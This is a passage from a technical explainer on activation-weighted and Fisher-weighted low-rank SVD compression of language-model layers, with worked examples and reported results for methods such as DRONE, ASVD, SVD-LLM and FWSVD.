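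A pattern can include inputs that the layer ignores. For example, with the correlated inputs from before, W = (1, 0) ignores channel 2, but its pattern is C(1, 0) = (1, 0.9), so channel 2 appears almost as strongly as channel 1. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) raises this objection to the neuroimaging formula. The pattern depends on the filter only through its predictions, and very different filters can predict equally well, including some that ignore whole regions of an image. In that paper's test, predictors with average errors within 6 percent of the original's produced patterns that looked very similar. In a network we know W exactly, so we can check the filter to see which inputs the component depends on.

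### An oblique projection

The inner product of a filter and a pattern is rᵢᵀpⱼ = vᵢᵀvⱼ, which is 1 for i = j and 0 otherwise. But two filters are generally not at right angles to each other, and neither are two patterns.

The 2×2 matrix from the first section, with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), shows this. Suppose that its inputs are uncorrelated with energies 7 and 2. Then WCWᵀ has rows (63, 84) and (84, 162), and its eigenvalues are 210 and 15. Leaving out the lengths of the vectors, the components are:

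| | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of dropping it (σᵢ²) | 210 | 15 |
| Output direction | (4, 7) | (7, −4) |
| Filter | (8, 7) | (1, −4) |
| Pattern | (4, 1) | (7, −8) |
| Plain input direction | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |

The output directions are perpendicular, while the two patterns meet at an angle of about 63 degrees. Re-sorting the plain parts by how much output error each one causes would not help in this example, because both plain input directions have an energy of 4.5 and the order stays the same. Dropping the weaker part gives an output error of 5 × 4.5 = 22.5. Activation-weighted truncation reduces the error to 15 by changing the directions themselves.

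Truncating to rank one is equivalent to replacing the input x with (r₁ᵀx)p₁ before applying W. Inputs along the pattern (4, 1) pass through unchanged, and inputs along (7, −8) go to zero. This replacement is an oblique projection. Applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, and it moves points onto the line through (4, 1) at a slant. The same truncation can also be done by applying the perpendicular projection UₖUₖᵀ to W's output.

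Bini, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out this asymmetry in *Learning Functional Subspaces for Neural Network Compression* and write that the kept and discarded input subspaces are not orthogonal unless C is a multiple of the identity. That condition is too strict, because C is not a multiple of the identity in the correlated example, yet the patterns lie along the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). WᵀW and C only need to share a set of perpendicular eigenvectors. Each filter and its pattern then point the same way as a plain input direction, and the data only change the order of the plain parts, as they did for diag(3, 1) in the previous section. Haufe and colleagues state that filters are proportional to patterns when the channels are uncorrelated, but this is guaranteed only if the channels also have equal energy, as the table shows.

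Bini and colleagues' compression method needs perpendicular projections on the input side, so they replace the oblique projection with the perpendicular one onto the same patterns. They derive the error this adds, which is zero only if the kept patterns are perpendicular to the discarded ones. In the example above, it adds about 20.8, raising the total error from 15 to 35.8, which is worse than plain truncation. Someone interpreting a network who deletes "everything perpendicular to the pattern" makes the same substitution and can introduce the same error.

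### Subtracting the mean

The derivation holds for inputs with any mean, as long as the layer's bias stays fixed. If we can adjust the bias, we should replace C with the covariance matrix, as Koike-Akino and colleagues pointed out, and the gain can be large.

Suppose W is the identity, the mean input is (10, 0), and the two coordinates vary independently with variances 1 and 4. The second-moment matrix C is then diag(101, 4). At rank 1, the uncentred method keeps the first coordinate and has an expected squared error of 4. If we use the covariance matrix instead, we keep the second coordinate and put the constant 10 into the bias, which reduces the error to 1. Centring and correcting the bias never increases the error at a given rank, because removing the mean never raises the eigenvalues of the output's second-moment matrix.

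Without centring, the top component may mostly describe a constant, which can mislead interpretation. In this example, 100 of the 101 units of energy in the first component come from the mean, which is the same for every input. The uncentred pattern Crᵢ also contains the mean input multiplied by rᵢᵀμ, so it can look like the average activation even when the reading varies for some other reason. Haufe and colleagues assume zero means, so their guarantees for patterns apply to the centred version.

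### Inputs that never occur

C has no inverse if the inputs have no component in some direction. This happens when the sample has fewer independent inputs than the layer has dimensions, or when the inputs are confined to a subspace. The output error then doesn't depend on what the replacement does in the missing directions, as in the DRONE example.

The earlier matrix W has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). If every calibration input is a multiple of (1, 0), the rank-one matrix with rows (3, 3t) and (4, 4t) reproduces W's calibration outputs exactly for any number t. Values as different as t = 0 and t = 1,000 therefore fit the calibration data equally well, but on the input (0, 1), W gives (0, 5) and the replacement gives (3t, 4t).

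In practice, the choice depends on the algorithm. Chen and colleagues, who introduced DRONE in *Data-Aware Low-Rank Compression for Large NLP Models*, handle a singular C in the appendix by inverting only the nonzero singular values of X. Their replacement outputs zero for any input perpendicular to all the calibration inputs, which here means t = 0. Saha and colleagues note that several solutions reach the same error when they update one of their two low-rank factors, and the solution they give also ignores directions missing from the calibration inputs.

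The formula UₖUₖᵀW gives t = 0.8 instead. Its squared error on (0, 1) is 9, the lowest for any t, compared with 25 for t = 0. More generally, if σₖ is larger than σₖ₊₁, the outputs of every optimal rank-k replacement lie in the span of u₁ to uₖ, and UₖUₖᵀWx is the point in that span closest to Wx. W therefore gives a reason to prefer UₖUₖᵀW, since it is at least as accurate as the other optimal replacements on every input, including those missing from the sample.

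Another common remedy is a ridge term, which replaces C with C + λI for some small positive λ. This matrix is always invertible, and the quantity to minimise becomes

tr(D C Dᵀ) + λ‖D‖_F².

The ridge adds λ times the plain squared weight error to the output error, which is equivalent to adding independent noise of variance λ to every input in each direction. When λ is very large, the solution approaches that of the plain SVD. As λ shrinks to zero, the solution approaches UₖUₖᵀW, again provided that σₖ is larger than σₖ₊₁. With the ridge, σᵢ² is the error under the altered matrix, which is slightly larger than the error on the calibration inputs.

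*CARE* shrinks the square root of C instead of C itself, using (1 − α)√C + αλI with α between 0 and 1. A direction with energy c is then weighted as if its energy were ((1 − α)√c + αλ)². A direction with no energy gets a weight of (αλ)², but the other weights change by amounts that depend on c, whereas adding a ridge to C would raise them all equally.

### Nearly singular matrices

Even if C is invertible, the filters can be unstable when some of its eigenvalues are tiny. Since rᵢᵀCrᵢ = 1, a filter that points along a direction with energy 0.0001 has length 100. Small errors in estimating that energy then cause large changes in the filter.

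The strongest components are largely safe from this. Because rᵢ = Wᵀuᵢ/σᵢ, a filter's length is at most the largest singular value of W divided by σᵢ, so only components that contribute little to the output can have extremely long filters. Compression discards those components anyway, but someone who interprets the layer's components from strongest to weakest will eventually reach filters that depend more on the calibration sample than on the layer. The warning about close singular values also applies, now to the gaps between the singular values of WS.

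Rounding error also limits accuracy, because computing C or WCWᵀ squares the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values. Single precision keeps about seven decimal digits, so an eigenvalue of WCWᵀ much smaller than a ten-millionth of the largest is lost to rounding. This affects any σᵢ well below about one three-thousandth of σ₁. Computing the SVD of the output matrix WX directly avoids the squaring but requires processing every recorded output instead of one square matrix.

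## How much do activation-aware methods gain, and on which data?

The activation-weighted SVD gives the smallest possible output error for a given rank, but only for one layer on the calibration inputs. Researchers have to measure whether that helps a whole network on other text. They have tested several methods that share three steps: multiply W by a matrix S, truncate the SVD of the product, and multiply by S⁻¹. The methods differ mainly in how they choose S.

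### DRONE: the full solution on BERT

Chen and colleagues gave the full solution in 2021 with DRONE. The method replaces W with WM, where M has rank k and is chosen to minimise ‖WX − WMX‖_F. Restricting the replacement to this form does not raise the minimum error, because the best replacement only produces outputs that W could also produce.

The solution uses the SVDs of both matrices. Write W = AΓBᵀ and X = PΛQᵀ, keeping only the nonzero singular values, and let Zₖ be the rank-k truncation of Z = ΓBᵀPΛ. Then

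M = BΓ⁻¹ZₖΛ⁻¹Pᵀ, and so WM = AZₖΛ⁻¹Pᵀ.

Since AZ = WPΛ, this is the activation-weighted truncation with S = PΛ. (Here SSᵀ is XXᵀ, without the division by n.)

Chen and colleagues compressed BERT separately for each of eight language tasks, using a random tenth of the task's training data for calibration. More data helped only slightly. They went through the model from the bottom up and gave each part a rank that kept the increase in loss within a budget, aiming to lose no more than about 3 percent in accuracy. They then ran plain SVD at the same ranks. On four of the tasks they also retrained both versions:

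| Task | Original | Plain SVD | Plain SVD, retrained | DRONE | DRONE, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 89.5 | 63.8 | 85.8 | 86.7 | 88.0 |
| RTE (entailment) | 72.6 | 47.3 | 63.5 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 53.4 | 12.4 | 24.4 | 52.5 | 53.2 |
| STS-B (similarity) | 87.8 | 33.6 | 66.3 | 85.8 | 87.8 |

DRONE beat plain SVD on every task, and without retraining it beat even the retrained plain SVD. Its advantage varied a lot between tasks. Retraining plain SVD closed most of the gap on MRPC but less than a third of it on CoLA.

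The comparison favours DRONE in two ways. Chen and colleagues chose the ranks using DRONE's loss, so different ranks might have suited plain SVD better. They also tested each compressed model on the same task its calibration data came from.

### ASVD: scaling each channel

Yuan, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *ASVD*, turned to large language models and used a much simpler S. It is diagonal, with one entry for each input channel:

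Sᵢᵢ = (average of |xᵢ| over the calibration inputs)^α.

Setting α to zero gives the plain SVD, and raising it gives more weight to channels with large activations. This S takes little computation and is easy to invert.

A diagonal S is a true factor of C only if the channels are uncorrelated and each entry is the channel's root mean square. ASVD's entries can fail the second condition even when α is 1, because they are then mean absolute values. For example, a channel that is 100 on one token in a hundred and zero otherwise has a mean absolute value of 1 but a root mean square of 10. ASVD gives it the same weight as a channel that is always 1 or −1, although it should get ten times as much.

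Correlations are a bigger problem, because no diagonal matrix can represent them. The appendix of *SVD-LLM* derives the squared error from dropping component i of WS when S is diagonal. In the notation used here, averaged over inputs, it is

σᵢ² (vᵢᵀS⁻¹CS⁻¹vᵢ).

The factor in brackets is the energy of the rescaled inputs along vᵢ. Scaling can give every channel the same energy, but the energy can still vary widely between directions that combine several channels.

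For example, let W have rows (2, −2) and (1, 1), and let its two inputs each have energy 1, with correlation 0.9. The channels are equal in size, so diagonal scaling changes nothing. The squared singular values are 8 for the part that computes twice the difference of the inputs and 2 for the part that computes their sum, so ASVD would drop the sum. But the inputs are nearly equal, so their difference is usually small. The input energy is 0.1 along (1, −1)/√2 and 1.9 along (1, 1)/√2. Dropping the difference therefore removes 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 units of output energy, while dropping the sum removes 2 × 1.9 = 3.8 units, or 83 percent of the total. Using the full C gives singular values of √3.8 for the sum and √0.8 for the difference, so truncation drops the difference.

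### LLaMA-7B with a fifth of its parameters removed

SVD-LLM brought the full C to large language models in 2024, with the Cholesky factor of XXᵀ as S. The preprint compared it with earlier methods on LLaMA-7B, which Meta had released the year before. All the activation-aware methods used 256 samples from WikiText-2 for calibration. With 20 percent of the parameters removed, the results were as follows. The first three columns are perplexities, on WikiText-2, on the newspaper text of the Penn Treebank (PTB) and on the web text of C4:

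| Method | WikiText-2 | PTB | C4 | Mean accuracy on seven reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.68 | 8.35 | 7.34 | 0.52 |
| Plain SVD | 20,061 | 20,306 | 18,800 | 0.31 |
| Fisher-weighted SVD | 1,727 | 2,152 | 1,511 | 0.32 |
| ASVD | 11.14 | 16.55 | 15.93 | 0.43 |
| SVD-LLM | 7.94 | 16.22 | 15.84 | 0.44 |

Plain truncation makes the model unusable. For comparison, guessing uniformly among LLaMA's 32,000 tokens would give a perplexity of 32,000. Most of the improvement comes from using the activations at all, even one channel at a time. The Fisher-weighted method, which weights by loss gradients instead, barely helps here.

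SVD-LLM's perplexity is 29 percent lower than ASVD's on WikiText-2, the source of the calibration data, but only 2 percent lower on PTB and 1 percent lower on C4. Its accuracy on the reasoning tasks is one percentage point higher.

ASVD also chooses a separate rank for each layer, so the 29 percent does not isolate the effect of correlations. Yuan and colleagues truncate one layer at a time to nine different sizes, measure the model's perplexity on the calibration data each time, and allocate ranks accordingly. On LLaMA-7B this search took about 5.5 hours, while SVD-LLM compressed the whole model in 15 minutes at a uniform ratio. *Large Language Model Compression via the Nested Activation-Aware Decomposition* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests a diagonal baseline and describes no rank search or exponent α for it. The baseline's perplexity on WikiText-2 was 91.85, against 7.89 for the full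 C. Correlations may therefore matter much more than the first table suggests, and ASVD's rank search may make up for most of the loss from leaving them out of S.

At higher compression, the gain extends to other text but is still largest on the calibration corpus, WikiText-2. With 30 percent of the parameters removed, SVD-LLM's perplexity was 81 percent below ASVD's on WikiText-2, 62 percent below on PTB and 39 percent below on C4.

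Plain SVD damages smaller LLaMA models far more than larger ones. At 20 percent compression, it gave a WikiText-2 perplexity of 20,061 on the 7-billion-parameter model, 946 at 13 billion, 54 at 30 billion and 11.27 at 65 billion. SVD-LLM gave 7.94, 6.61, 5.63 and 6.58 on the same models. Its perplexity was lower by a factor of about 2,500 on the smallest model and 1.7 on the largest.

Fine-tuning also narrows the gaps. *SVD-LLM* reports results after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small low-rank corrections to the weights. At 20 percent compression, ASVD scored 8.37 and SVD-LLM 7.78, a difference of 7 percent. At 50 percent, the difference was still 39 percent.

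### Replacing the Cholesky step

The Cholesky factorisation needs XXᵀ to be positive definite, which means that in every direction at least one input has a nonzero component. In *SVD-LLM V2*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2025) tested two randomly chosen weight matrices from LLaMA-3 8B. The Cholesky step failed on one. On the other, rounding errors left the layer's output error 22 percent above the theoretical minimum at 20 percent compression and 70 percent above it at 60 percent compression.

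SVD-LLM V2 takes the SVD of XXᵀ instead. If the singular vectors are the columns of P and the singular values are on the diagonal of Λ², then S = PΛ, the same S as in DRONE. On both matrices this reached the theoretical minimum. SVD-LLM V2 also varies the compression ratio between layers, according to how much error compression would cause in each. On LLaMA-7B at 20 percent compression, the new S alone lowered perplexity on WikiText-2 from 7.94 to 7.43, the varying ratios alone lowered it to 7.91, and the two together lowered it to 7.12.

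Lu and colleagues found no such benefit from changing S. On the same model, with the same compression and kind of calibration data, both factors scored 7.89. At 50 percent compression the Cholesky version was marginally better, at 26.61 against 26.78. The two give the same result in exact arithmetic, as the previous section showed, so the gain in SVD-LLM V2 comes from avoiding numerical problems, whose severity depends on the software. Wang and colleagues added small amounts of noise to get the Cholesky step to run, which may have hurt the older method in their comparison.

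SVD-LLM V2 improved more on C4 than on the calibration corpus, cutting C4 perplexity by 34 percent, from 15.84 to 10.47. Wang and colleagues separate the effects of their two changes only on WikiText-2, so the cause of this larger gain is unclear.

Low-rank methods can be used instead of quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits, or combined with it. When LLaMA-7B was compressed to 2.8 gigabytes, SVD-LLM V2 alone had a perplexity of 119 on WikiText-2, far worse than the 16.28 of GPTQ, a standard quantisation method, at three bits per weight. Removing 30 percent of the parameters with SVD-LLM V2 and then applying GPTQ at four bits gave a perplexity of 9.97.

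### A comparison from 2026

LLaMA-7B is now an old model, and the scores above are mainly of historical interest. *CARE* (2026) compared these methods on newer ones, though it compressed only the matrices that produce keys and values, the vectors that attention layers store for every earlier token. The calibration data came from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers. The perplexities are on WikiText-2, with the same rank in every layer:

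| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, rank 512 | Llama-3.1-8B, rank 256 | Qwen3-4B, rank 512 | Qwen3-4B, rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.21 | 7.21 | 10.04 | 10.04 |
| Plain SVD | 45.40 | 537.57 | 33.97 | 2,561.97 |
| ASVD | 12.02 | 312.86 | 15.49 | 63.15 |
| SVD-LLM V2 | 9.63 | 47.28 | 11.88 | 22.88 |
| CARE | 9.64 | 48.35 | 12.03 | 22.08 |

Rank 512 halves the storage for keys and values, and rank 256 cuts it by three quarters. The order of the methods is the same as before. SVD-LLM V2 and CARE are nearly tied, as expected, because both use the full C and differ only in the choice of root and a little shrinkage.

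These results also suggest that the full C helps on text outside its calibration corpus. The calibration and test texts differ here, and SVD-LLM V2's perplexity is still 20 to 23 percent lower than ASVD's at rank 512 and 64 to 85 percent lower at rank 256.

CARE's other version assigns different ranks to different layers, based on the singular values of WS. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised average accuracy from 50.0 to 52.6 percent at rank 256, but doubled perplexity to 19.50 at rank 512. The compressed Llama with uniform ranks averages 62.3 percent at rank 512, above the original model's 58.2. This suggests some inconsistency in the scoring, which makes the accuracies hard to compare with the original's.

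### Text unlike the calibration data

*SVD-LLM* tests the dependence on data more directly by changing the calibration corpus. Replacing WikiText-2 samples with C4 samples raised the compressed LLaMA-7B's perplexity on WikiText-2 from 7.94 to 8.62. Perplexity fell from 15.84 to 13.77 on C4, and from 16.22 to 14.63 on PTB, which neither sample came from. The more varied web text gave a better C for PTB's newspaper text than Wikipedia did. The preprint describes the method's sensitivity to calibration data as limited, since the largest change was about 13 percent. But all three changes are much larger than the 1 to 2 percent gap between SVD-LLM and ASVD on PTB and C4.

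Lu and colleagues tested texts further from the calibration data, including Chinese and Japanese. Their remedy, nested decomposition, splits the rank k into k₁ + k₂ and works in two steps:

1. Compute the activation-weighted truncation W₁ of rank k₁.
2. Take the plain SVD of what is left, W − W₁, and add its first k₂ parts to W₁.

The first step can leave large errors in the weights wherever the calibration inputs have little energy. The second step removes the largest of the remaining weight errors without using the data. The result takes no more space than an ordinary rank-k truncation.

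The table gives perplexities for LLaMA-7B with 30 percent of its parameters removed and WikiText-2 as the calibration corpus. Similarity is the average cosine similarity between the activations on each test set and those on the calibration set. The last two columns show results when the second step gets 5 and 20 percent of the rank, respectively.

| Test text | Similarity | Original | Activation-weighted | Nested, 5% | Nested, 20% |
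|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 0.94 | 5.68 | 9.51 | 9.64 | 10.09 |
| C4 | 0.75 | 7.34 | 25.81 | 24.41 | 24.09 |
| AlpacaEval | 0.72 | 3.39 | 9.45 | 8.85 | 8.59 |
| PTB | 0.59 | 8.35 | 27.11 | 25.19 | 26.19 |
| MCTest | 0.58 | 1.97 | 3.06 | 3.02 | 2.98 |
| SNIPS | 0.52 | 5.88 | 17.89 | 15.74 | 15.78 |
| CMRC (Chinese) | 0.46 | 5.77 | 688 | 578 | 250 |
| AlpacaEval (Japanese) | 0.45 | 5.36 | 813 | 368 | 205 |

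The compressed model looks usable on WikiText-2 but has lost nearly all its ability in Chinese and Japanese. Nested decomposition lowers perplexity on every test set except WikiText-2, where perplexity rises slightly. The average reduction on the other seven is 14.7 percent with the 5 percent split and 24.6 percent with the 20 percent split. The reductions are largest in Chinese and Japanese, but a perplexity of 205 is still too high to be useful for a model that started at 5.36.

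Similarity separates the two foreign-language sets from the rest but doesn't predict how much perplexity rises on the English ones. Perplexity rises by a factor of 3.5 on C4, which has a similarity of 0.75, but by a factor of only 1.6 on MCTest, which has a similarity of 0.58. One average cosine gives little information about which directions a text uses or whether the truncation removed them.

The mismatch degraded larger models less. At the same 30 percent compression, the activation-weighted version had a perplexity on Japanese text of 82 for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA and 17.6 for the 30-billion-parameter one. The average benefit of nesting also fell, to 3.1 percent on the 30-billion-parameter model.

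On OPT-6.7B, another language model from Meta, nesting lowered perplexity even on WikiText-2, from 27.66 to 19.55. Nesting cannot have lowered the layers' output errors on identical calibration inputs, because the activation-weighted truncation is already optimal there. The improvement might come from rounding errors in the first method, a poor estimate of C, or a mismatch between layer error and the model's predictions. Lu and colleagues don't separate these explanations. Their baselines also don't include a ridge term, which likewise trades output error against weight error, but in a single step, so it is unclear how much the second decomposition adds.

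### How many tokens does C need?

Even with the right corpus, the calibration data are only a sample, and C has about 8.4 million distinct entries to estimate for a layer of width 4,096.

For a direction chosen in advance, a modest sample is enough. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, the estimated energy along that direction has a relative error of about √(2/n), or 1.6 percent with 8,192 tokens. But the SVD chooses its directions after seeing the sample, and can pick ones whose energy the sample happens to overstate or understate. Random matrix theory gives the range of error over all directions at once. The ratio of estimated to true energy runs from about (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))², where d is the width of the layer. For d = 4,096:

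| Tokens | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 0.09 | 2.9 |
| 524,288 | 0.83 | 1.18 |

The second row matches the size of Kalle and colleagues' sample. Real text needs more tokens than these figures suggest, because neighbouring tokens are far from independent: they share a topic and context.

This error has little effect on compression results. When Wang and colleagues varied the number of calibration samples and the random seed, perplexity on WikiText-2 changed by no more than 1 percent. In *CARE*, accuracy stopped improving beyond 512 samples, and the default for further experiments is 256 samples of 32 tokens each, or 8,192 tokens in total. Chen and colleagues likewise found that a tenth of the training data was enough.

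### Close singular values need the most data

Stable perplexity does not mean that the individual directions are stable. The output directions uᵢ are the principal components of the layer's output, so the output's coordinates along uᵢ and uⱼ have an average product of zero. In a sample of n tokens, the average product is not exactly zero. Under the same assumptions as before, its typical size is σᵢσⱼ/√n. The sample then appears to contain a slight correlation between the two coordinates, and the estimated direction tilts from uᵢ towards uⱼ by about

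σᵢσⱼ / (√n |σᵢ² − σⱼ²|) radians,

as long as the angle is small. The numerator, divided by √n, is the noise, and |σᵢ² − σⱼ²| is the difference in output energy that tells the two directions apart.

If the smaller singular value is 10 percent below the larger, 8,192 tokens give a typical tilt of 3 degrees. Keeping the tilt at 3 degrees takes about 900,000 tokens if the values are 1 percent apart, and about 90 million if 0.1 percent apart. Large layers have many close singular values, and each direction tilts towards all those with nearby values at once. This error also affects the filters and patterns, because both depend on uᵢ.

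Such mixing hardly affects compression, so two calibration samples could give equally good compressed models but quite different components. Perplexity is therefore a poor test of whether the directions are reliable. A better test, adapted from Eckart and Young's check, is to split the calibration data in half, decompose WS separately for each half, and compare the directions, or the subspaces that groups of them span.

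### Directions of the weights and the data

More tokens reduce the sampling error, but the directions still depend on the corpus. Even with unlimited data, Wikipedia and Japanese text would have different second-moment matrices, and so would give different decompositions of the same W.

For the matrix with rows (2, −2) and (1, 1), a small change in the correlation between the inputs can change which component is largest. If each input has energy 1 and their correlation is ρ, the first row, which computes the difference, contributes 8(1 − ρ) to the output energy, and the second, which computes the sum, contributes 2(1 + ρ). These are equal at ρ = 0.6, so the difference is the top component on a corpus with a correlation of 0.5, and the sum is the top component on one with 0.7. At exactly 0.6, any pair of perpendicular output directions would do equally well. If the two inputs also have unequal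 energies, the output directions themselves rotate.

An activation-weighted direction therefore depends on both the weights and the input distribution, so any report of one has to name the corpus as well as the layer. Some properties of the weighted decomposition seem to carry over between corpora. *CARE* allocates rank to each layer from the singular values of WS, and the allocations were very similar for Alpaca, WikiText-2, PTB and C4. But directions can differ even when singular values are similar. In the example, correlations of 0.5 and about 0.62 both give a top component with an output energy of at least 3, but that component is the difference in one case and the sum in the other.

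## How does Fisher information change the weighting?

Activation-weighted SVD uses the full second-moment matrix of a layer's inputs, but it weights output errors equally in all directions. Some output errors may raise the network's loss sharply, while others of the same size barely raise it. Fisher-weighted methods use gradients to estimate these differences.

### From the loss to a weighted error

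Let L be the average loss over some data, and replace W with W − D. For small D,

change in L ≈ −Σᵢⱼ (∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ)Dᵢⱼ + ½ vec(D)ᵀ H vec(D).

Here vec(D) stacks the columns of D into a vector, and H is the Hessian, which holds the second derivative of L for every pair of weights. If the trained weights are at a minimum of L, the first derivatives are zero and only the quadratic term remains. The best rank-k replacement then minimizes this term.

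The Hessian is too large to store. For one layer of Llama 2 7B with 45 million weights, it has about 2 × 10¹⁵ entries, according to Chekalina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026) in *Scalable Kronecker-Factored Fisher Approximation for Neural Network Parameter Sensitivity*. Second derivatives also take a lot of computation, so compression methods usually use the Fisher information matrix instead, which needs only first derivatives.

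Let p(y|x) be the probability that the model assigns to the answer y for the input x, and let G be the gradient of −log p(y|x) with respect to W. The Fisher information matrix is

F = E[vec(G) vec(G)ᵀ],

where y comes from the model's own predictions. The empirical Fisher uses the same formula with the answers in the data, such as the correct label or the actual next token. Its diagonal holds the average squared gradient of each weight.

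For a single token, G = gxᵀ, where g is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. Substituting this gives

vec(D)ᵀ F vec(D) = E[(gᵀDx)²].

Up to its sign, gᵀDx is the first-order change in the loss on one input. At a minimum of the loss, these changes average to zero over the data, but their squares do not. Fisher information therefore heavily penalizes weight errors that strongly affect individual predictions, even if the effects cancel on average.

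### When the Fisher can replace the Hessian

Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) explain in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* when the Fisher is a justified substitute for the Hessian. For squared error and cross-entropy, the usual training losses, the Fisher equals the Hessian minus the terms that come from curvature in the network's function. These terms shrink as the model fits the data better and vanish if the fit is perfect.

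The empirical Fisher has no such guarantee. Suppose the model is a single linear layer with two outputs, and the loss is half the squared error. The Hessian gives errors in both outputs equal weight. The empirical Fisher uses gradients that are proportional to the model's remaining error. If that error is typically 0.1 on the first output and 1 on the second, independently of the input, the second output gets 100 times the weight. If the model fits every example perfectly, the empirical Fisher is zero, although changing the weights would still raise the loss.

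Kunstner and colleagues show that the empirical Fisher approaches the Fisher at a minimum if the model can reproduce the true distribution of answers and has enough data to learn it, but they consider both conditions unlikely in practice. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) calls the empirical Fisher "considerably less useful" as a curvature matrix. The collapse to zero is probably a greater danger for a small classifier trained repeatedly on the same examples than for a language model, which cannot predict ordinary text with certainty. Even without the collapse, the two matrices are not necessarily equal.

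Estimating the true Fisher takes no more computation. For each input, we draw one answer from the model's predictions and compute the gradient for that answer. The true Fisher also suits compression better because it is the Hessian of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Half of vec(D)ᵀFvec(D) therefore approximates how far the compressed model's predictions move from the original's. This divergence is zero at D = 0 and never negative, so it has no first-order term there, even if the original weights don't minimize the training loss.

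### FWSVD: one weight for each input channel

Hsu and colleagues used only the diagonal of the empirical Fisher in their method, FWSVD. Each weight Wᵢⱼ then has its own importance Fᵢⱼ, and the quantity to minimise is

Σᵢⱼ Fᵢⱼ Dᵢⱼ².

This problem has no closed-form solution in general. If every Fᵢⱼ were a product bᵢaⱼ, we could solve it by multiplying row i by √bᵢ and column j by √aⱼ, truncating the SVD of the scaled matrix and undoing the scaling, but arbitrary importances do not factor this way.

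Hsu and colleagues therefore gave all the weights that multiply the same input channel a shared importance, the sum of their individual ones. In the notation used here, S is diagonal with Sⱼⱼ = √(Σᵢ Fᵢⱼ), and the rest of the method is the same as before. (Their paper writes the layer as XW, so its rows are the columns of W here.)

They tested the method on BERT, fine-tuned separately for each task. Keeping 33 percent of the ranks in the transformer layers reduced the model from 109.5 to 66.5 million parameters. Hua, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Numerical Optimizations for Weighted Low-rank Estimation on Language Model*, later repeated the comparison with a separate importance for every weight. They searched for the two low-rank factors numerically, starting with the Adam optimiser and switching to ordinary stochastic gradient descent once the loss fell below a threshold computed from FWSVD's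 solution. The scores are averages over seven tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding:

| Method | Without further fine-tuning | With further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SVD | 42.9 | 80.1 |
| FWSVD | 59.4 | 82.2 |
| Separate importance for every weight | 66.9 | 83.1 |

The original model scored 84.1. Sharing importances within a channel lowered the score by 7.5 points before the second round of fine-tuning and by 0.9 points after it. FWSVD also ranked components more sensibly in the group-removal experiment described earlier. Removing the smallest tenth of its components lowered performance by 0.2 percent, compared with 4.9 percent for plain SVD.

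The gains are large, but FWSVD uses very little of what the gradients contain. For gradients from single tokens, Fᵢⱼ = E[gᵢ²xⱼ²], and summing over i gives

Sⱼⱼ² = E[‖g‖² xⱼ²].

This is the energy of input channel j, with more weight on tokens that have large gradients. If gradient size were unrelated to the inputs, FWSVD would scale each channel by its root mean square, much as ASVD scales it by a power of its average size. Summing over outputs also removes all information about which outputs affect the loss most.

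FWSVD also needs a task's objective and training data, so Hsu and colleagues consider it better suited to a model tuned for one task than to a general one. Its poor results on LLaMA-7B in the previous section are consistent with this, but they could have other causes.

### Weighting both sides

To keep information about the outputs, we can approximate the Fisher with two smaller matrices. A, which is d_in × d_in, describes the inputs. B, which is d_out × d_out, describes how strongly the loss depends on errors in the outputs. Their Kronecker product A ⊗ B assigns the value BᵢₖAⱼₗ to the pair of weights Wᵢⱼ and Wₖₗ. For our example layer, this replaces about 2 × 10¹⁵ numbers with two matrices of ordinary size.

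Suppose that the weights are at a minimum and that A ⊗ B equals the Hessian exactly. Write A = L_A L_Aᵀ and B = L_B L_Bᵀ, with L_A and L_B invertible. Since (A ⊗ B)vec(D) = vec(BDA) for symmetric A,

½ vec(D)ᵀ(A ⊗ B)vec(D) = ½ tr(DᵀBDA) = ½‖L_Bᵀ D L_A‖_F².

The Eckart–Young theorem applies as before. We compute L_BᵀWL_A = UΣVᵀ, keep the k largest singular values and undo both multiplications:

W′ = L_B⁻ᵀ Uₖ Σₖ Vₖᵀ L_A⁻¹.

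Dropping component i raises the loss by ½σᵢ² in the quadratic approximation, and the increases from dropping several components add up. Chekalina and colleagues state this solution in a theorem that also assumes the weights follow a matrix-variate normal distribution, but the derivation does not need that assumption.

The earlier methods all choose particular values for A and B, apart from constant factors:

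| Method | A, for the inputs | B, for the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SVD | Identity | Identity |
| ASVD | Diagonal, from average channel sizes | Identity |
| FWSVD | Diagonal, from squared gradients | Identity |
| Activation-weighted SVD | C | Identity |
| Two-sided SVD | Full matrix | Full matrix |

Setting A = C and B = I gives L_A = S, and the loss change becomes ½‖DS‖_F², half the average squared output error. The activation-weighted SVD is therefore the right choice if output errors of equal size raise the loss equally, regardless of direction or input. *FastKron* (2026) finds the same identity matrix in the quantisation method GPTQ and attributes it to GPTQ treating all output features identically.

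A small example shows what B changes. Take the earlier layer that copies two inputs with energy 1 and correlation 0.9. Suppose that the loss counts squared errors in the second output four times as much, so that B = diag(1, 4). The best rank-one replacements are then:

| | Squared error, output 1 | Squared error, output 2 | Total | Total weighted by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-weighted | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
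| Two-sided | 0.129 | 0.007 | 0.136 | 0.157 |

The two-sided method has a larger total output error but is much more accurate on the second output. Its output directions are the vectors L_B⁻ᵀuᵢ, which are about 60 degrees apart in this example. They are no longer the principal components of the output. Measuring how much of a component an output contains requires a different vector, L_Buᵢ, so the distinction between filters and patterns now applies to the outputs as well as the inputs.

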